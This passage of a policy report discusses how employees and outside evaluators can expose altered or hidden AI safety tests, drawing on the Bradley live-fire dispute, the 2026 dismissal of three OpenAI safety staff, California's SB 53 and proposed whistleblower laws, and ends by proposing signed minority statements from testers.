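The protections described so far can all miss a change that only insiders know about. A published hash shows that nobody has altered a registered plan, but the developer could still have run the test in secret beforehand. A redaction statement covers what a company removed from a report, but not a failed run that the company never handed over. In such cases, outsiders depend on someone who saw what happened and is willing to tell them.

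### Four ways to object

| Form | Who learns of it | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent | Anyone who reads the test's file | Puts a dated disagreement next to the result | The organization may keep the file private |
| Internal complaint | Managers, perhaps the board | Can get the test corrected before anyone relies on it | The people who changed the test may handle the complaint |
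| Report to an outside evaluator or regulator | Someone who can investigate | Brings in a judge with less at stake | May breach a confidentiality rule, and the evaluator may be unable to publish |
| Public leak | Everyone | Management cannot stop it | Often incomplete, may reveal dangerous details, and can cost the source a career |

A complaint is a request for someone to act, whereas a dissent only puts a disagreement on record and can therefore succeed even if management rejects the argument. People often try several forms of objection in turn, as General Van Riper did in 2002 with a complaint, a memorandum and an e-mail that reached the press.

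In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Making a leak the last resort is sensible, but a developer may release a model within weeks of testing it, so an employee who has to wait for an internal process to fail could easily be too late.

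### The Bradley tests

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle carries infantry into battle, along with its own fuel, ammunition and antitank missiles. In the early 1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the office of the secretary of defense, proposed firing Soviet weapons at Bradleys loaded for combat to find out what would happen to the soldiers inside. The Pentagon set up a joint program of live-fire tests in 1984, but the Army tested its own vehicle through its Ballistic Research Laboratory.

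The laboratory preferred to start with smaller, controlled tests of armor and components. Its engineers wanted data for the computer models they used to predict damage, and a random shot at a fully loaded vehicle might destroy it and provide only one data point. They also considered it wasteful to fire large antitank weapons at the Bradley, because they already knew its armor could not stop them. The Army had designed that armor mainly to protect against heavy machine guns and shell fragments.

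Burton thought leaving out those shots was dishonest. In his 1993 memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, he also accused the laboratory of choosing aim points that were unlikely to set off the ammunition inside. The memoir is one participant's account, and the 1998 television comedy based on it is even weaker evidence. But Congress's auditors published their own concerns about the Army's vulnerability testing in February 1986.

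The Army wanted useful data, which was a good reason for controlled tests however well the Bradley performed. The argument about waste is weaker, because it ruled out shots on the grounds that the vehicle would fail. Knowing that a missile would get through the armor was not enough to predict how many soldiers would die, or whether moving the ammunition would save some of them. Burton's tests could have shown both. Full-scale shots alone would still have been a poor substitute for the laboratory's work, because testers cannot cover every angle and weapon by destroying a few vehicles.

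In 1984 the Air Force tried to transfer Burton to Alaska. Members of Congress objected, and he stayed. In 1986 it ordered him to a base in Ohio, and he retired instead. Officers change posts every few years, so the military can easily remove a critic by transferring him, and it is hard to prove that the transfer was improper.

The dispute changed the vehicle and the law. The Army added armor and liners to catch flying fragments, and changed how the Bradley stored its ammunition. In 1986 Congress required realistic live-fire tests of major new combat systems before full production. Testers must fire weapons the system is likely to face at a system "configured for combat", with the main emphasis on casualties. The secretary of defense must report the results to Congress. The secretary can waive the full tests as too expensive and impractical, but normally has to tell Congress early in development,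 before there are test results that could influence the decision.

That law protected the test but not the officer who had asked for it. Congress passed a separate law in 1988 to protect members of the armed forces who take complaints to Congress or an inspector general. The Pentagon's independent test office took over supervision of live-fire testing in the 1990s, so a later officer in Burton's position would have had the support of an office with legal authority.

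### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang was a program manager. None of the three has publicly alleged that OpenAI altered a test, but their case is relevant because outside evaluators learn about altered tests mainly from people in jobs like theirs.

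The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on October 1. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's explanation at the time, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied with an open letter on October 8. The next day OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a breach of trust and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, 2026). The company referred to a "thorough investigation" (*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, CBS News, 2026) but did not publish the findings.

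The three described different reasons. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni recalled being told in the exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's e-mail. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

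The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This implies that some of the mishandling concerned that work, which fits what Korbak remembers hearing. The accounts differ on whether the contact with the evaluator broke a rule. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". They say that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood, and that Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

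To decide between these accounts, an outsider would need the policy in force on the day, the messages in question, and the company's written reasons, none of which is public. OpenAI may have good reasons for the dismissals that it cannot disclose without repeating the breach or exposing private personnel matters. But it could have given those reasons in writing to the people it dismissed, or let an outside investigator read the file and confirm that the rule was in place before the conduct.

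The letter says that the dismissals have frightened the researchers' former colleagues. The three researchers have an interest in saying so, but their colleagues could be afraid even if OpenAI acted in good faith. If employees cannot tell which conversation with an evaluator broke the rules, cautious ones will talk to evaluators less. In an internal memo, OpenAI told staff that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping its promises to outside evaluators and setting clear rules for working with them, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

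The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was one of the four groups that signed agreements with the company on November 16. Their warning about narrower access is better supported, because the November terms fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected AI company employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for certain reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports.

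Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticize the law for covering safety warnings only when the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A tester who has seen only a changed pass mark would struggle to show that. But employees can also report violations of the law itself, according to the digest of the bill reproduced by CalMatters. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knew that a company had hidden a failed run and announced a pass could have a fairly strong claim to protection. If the company had instead loosened its framework and published the change, there might be nothing unlawful to report.

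Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company has to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. The summaries make it harder for a manager to hide a complaint, but a developer could release several models between them.

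These protections do not cover contractors, so a freelance red teamer who saw the same failed run would not have them. They also exclude employees whose work does not involve safety incidents, although California's general law on reporting illegal conduct may help those employees. METR and other outside evaluators are neither covered employees nor among the listed recipients. An OpenAI employee therefore has a right under SB 53 to tell the attorney general about a hidden run, but needs the company's permission to tell METR.

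Federal law adds little protection. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger protection, say that the main federal whistleblower statute covers only government employees, while private-sector protections mostly apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August.

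Even the defense bill amendment might not protect an evaluator like METR, which may not count as a contractor because it takes no payment from the companies it examines. Those companies cannot fire METR's staff, but they can stop inviting them to run evaluations. A law to protect evaluators would need to forbid companies from ending their access in response to a finding.

### Confidentiality and dissent

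The commercial and security reasons for redacting evaluators' reports apply equally to what staff tell outsiders. Companies also need to rely on their staff to follow the rules, and OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

Companies have misused confidentiality as well. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such an agreement protects the company from criticism even when the critic reveals no secrets.

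Most of the conflict disappears when an employee reports only that a test changed, because a test's history reveals little about the model. Companies could publish a short rule allowing staff to tell an embedded evaluator anything about how the company planned, ran, scored or repeated a safety test. The evaluator would then be responsible for keeping technical secrets. Some cases would still be hard, such as a failed run whose existence reveals an unannounced model, but the evaluator could report the run without naming the model.

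### A signed minority statement

Anyone who designed, ran or scored a test could be given the right to file a minority statement, which is a short dissent. The company would have to attach it wherever it reported the result, including the system card, the risk report and the papers for its board. The statement would give the original rule, the change, its date, who approved it, and the score under the old rule. The company could publish a reply but not edit the statement. An outside evaluator would remove any dangerous details.

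The requirement to attach the tester's report is essential. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate recorded that Air Force intelligence did not think Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. The version published that month left out this dissent, as the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004. The public therefore did not know about a disagreement that officials could weigh when they read the secret estimate.

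A statement of this kind would have advantages over a leak. The tester would not have to break a promise, readers would see the objection and the reply together, and the decision-maker would see both before release. A signature would discourage careless accusations and show readers that the objection came from someone who was there.

Signing the report would expose the tester. On a team of five, leaving off the name would hardly hide anyone, so the right to file would do little for testers without protection against dismissal. On larger teams, it would help if the outside evaluator kept the signature private and confirmed publicly that the writer had worked on the test.

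The greater danger is that readers would treat silence as approval. Suppose that companies rewrite 20% of tests, and that testers file statements on half of those and, mistakenly, on 5% of the rest. A statement then raises the chance that a test was rewritten from 20% to about 71%, and silence lowers it to about 12%. Now suppose that fear cuts the filing rates to 10% and 1%. A statement still raises the chance to about 71%, but silence lowers it only to about 19%. These rates are invented, but they show why a company with frightened staff should get almost no credit for a report without dissent.

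Companies might also choose agreeable testers, or bury one serious objection among many trivial ones. Limiting each objection to one page and requiring it to cite a specific rule, run or score would reduce the clutter. Letting at least one outside evaluator file objections would make it harder to pick a team that never objects. A company could try this without a new law by writing the right to file objections into its next agreement with an evaluator and its own staff rules.
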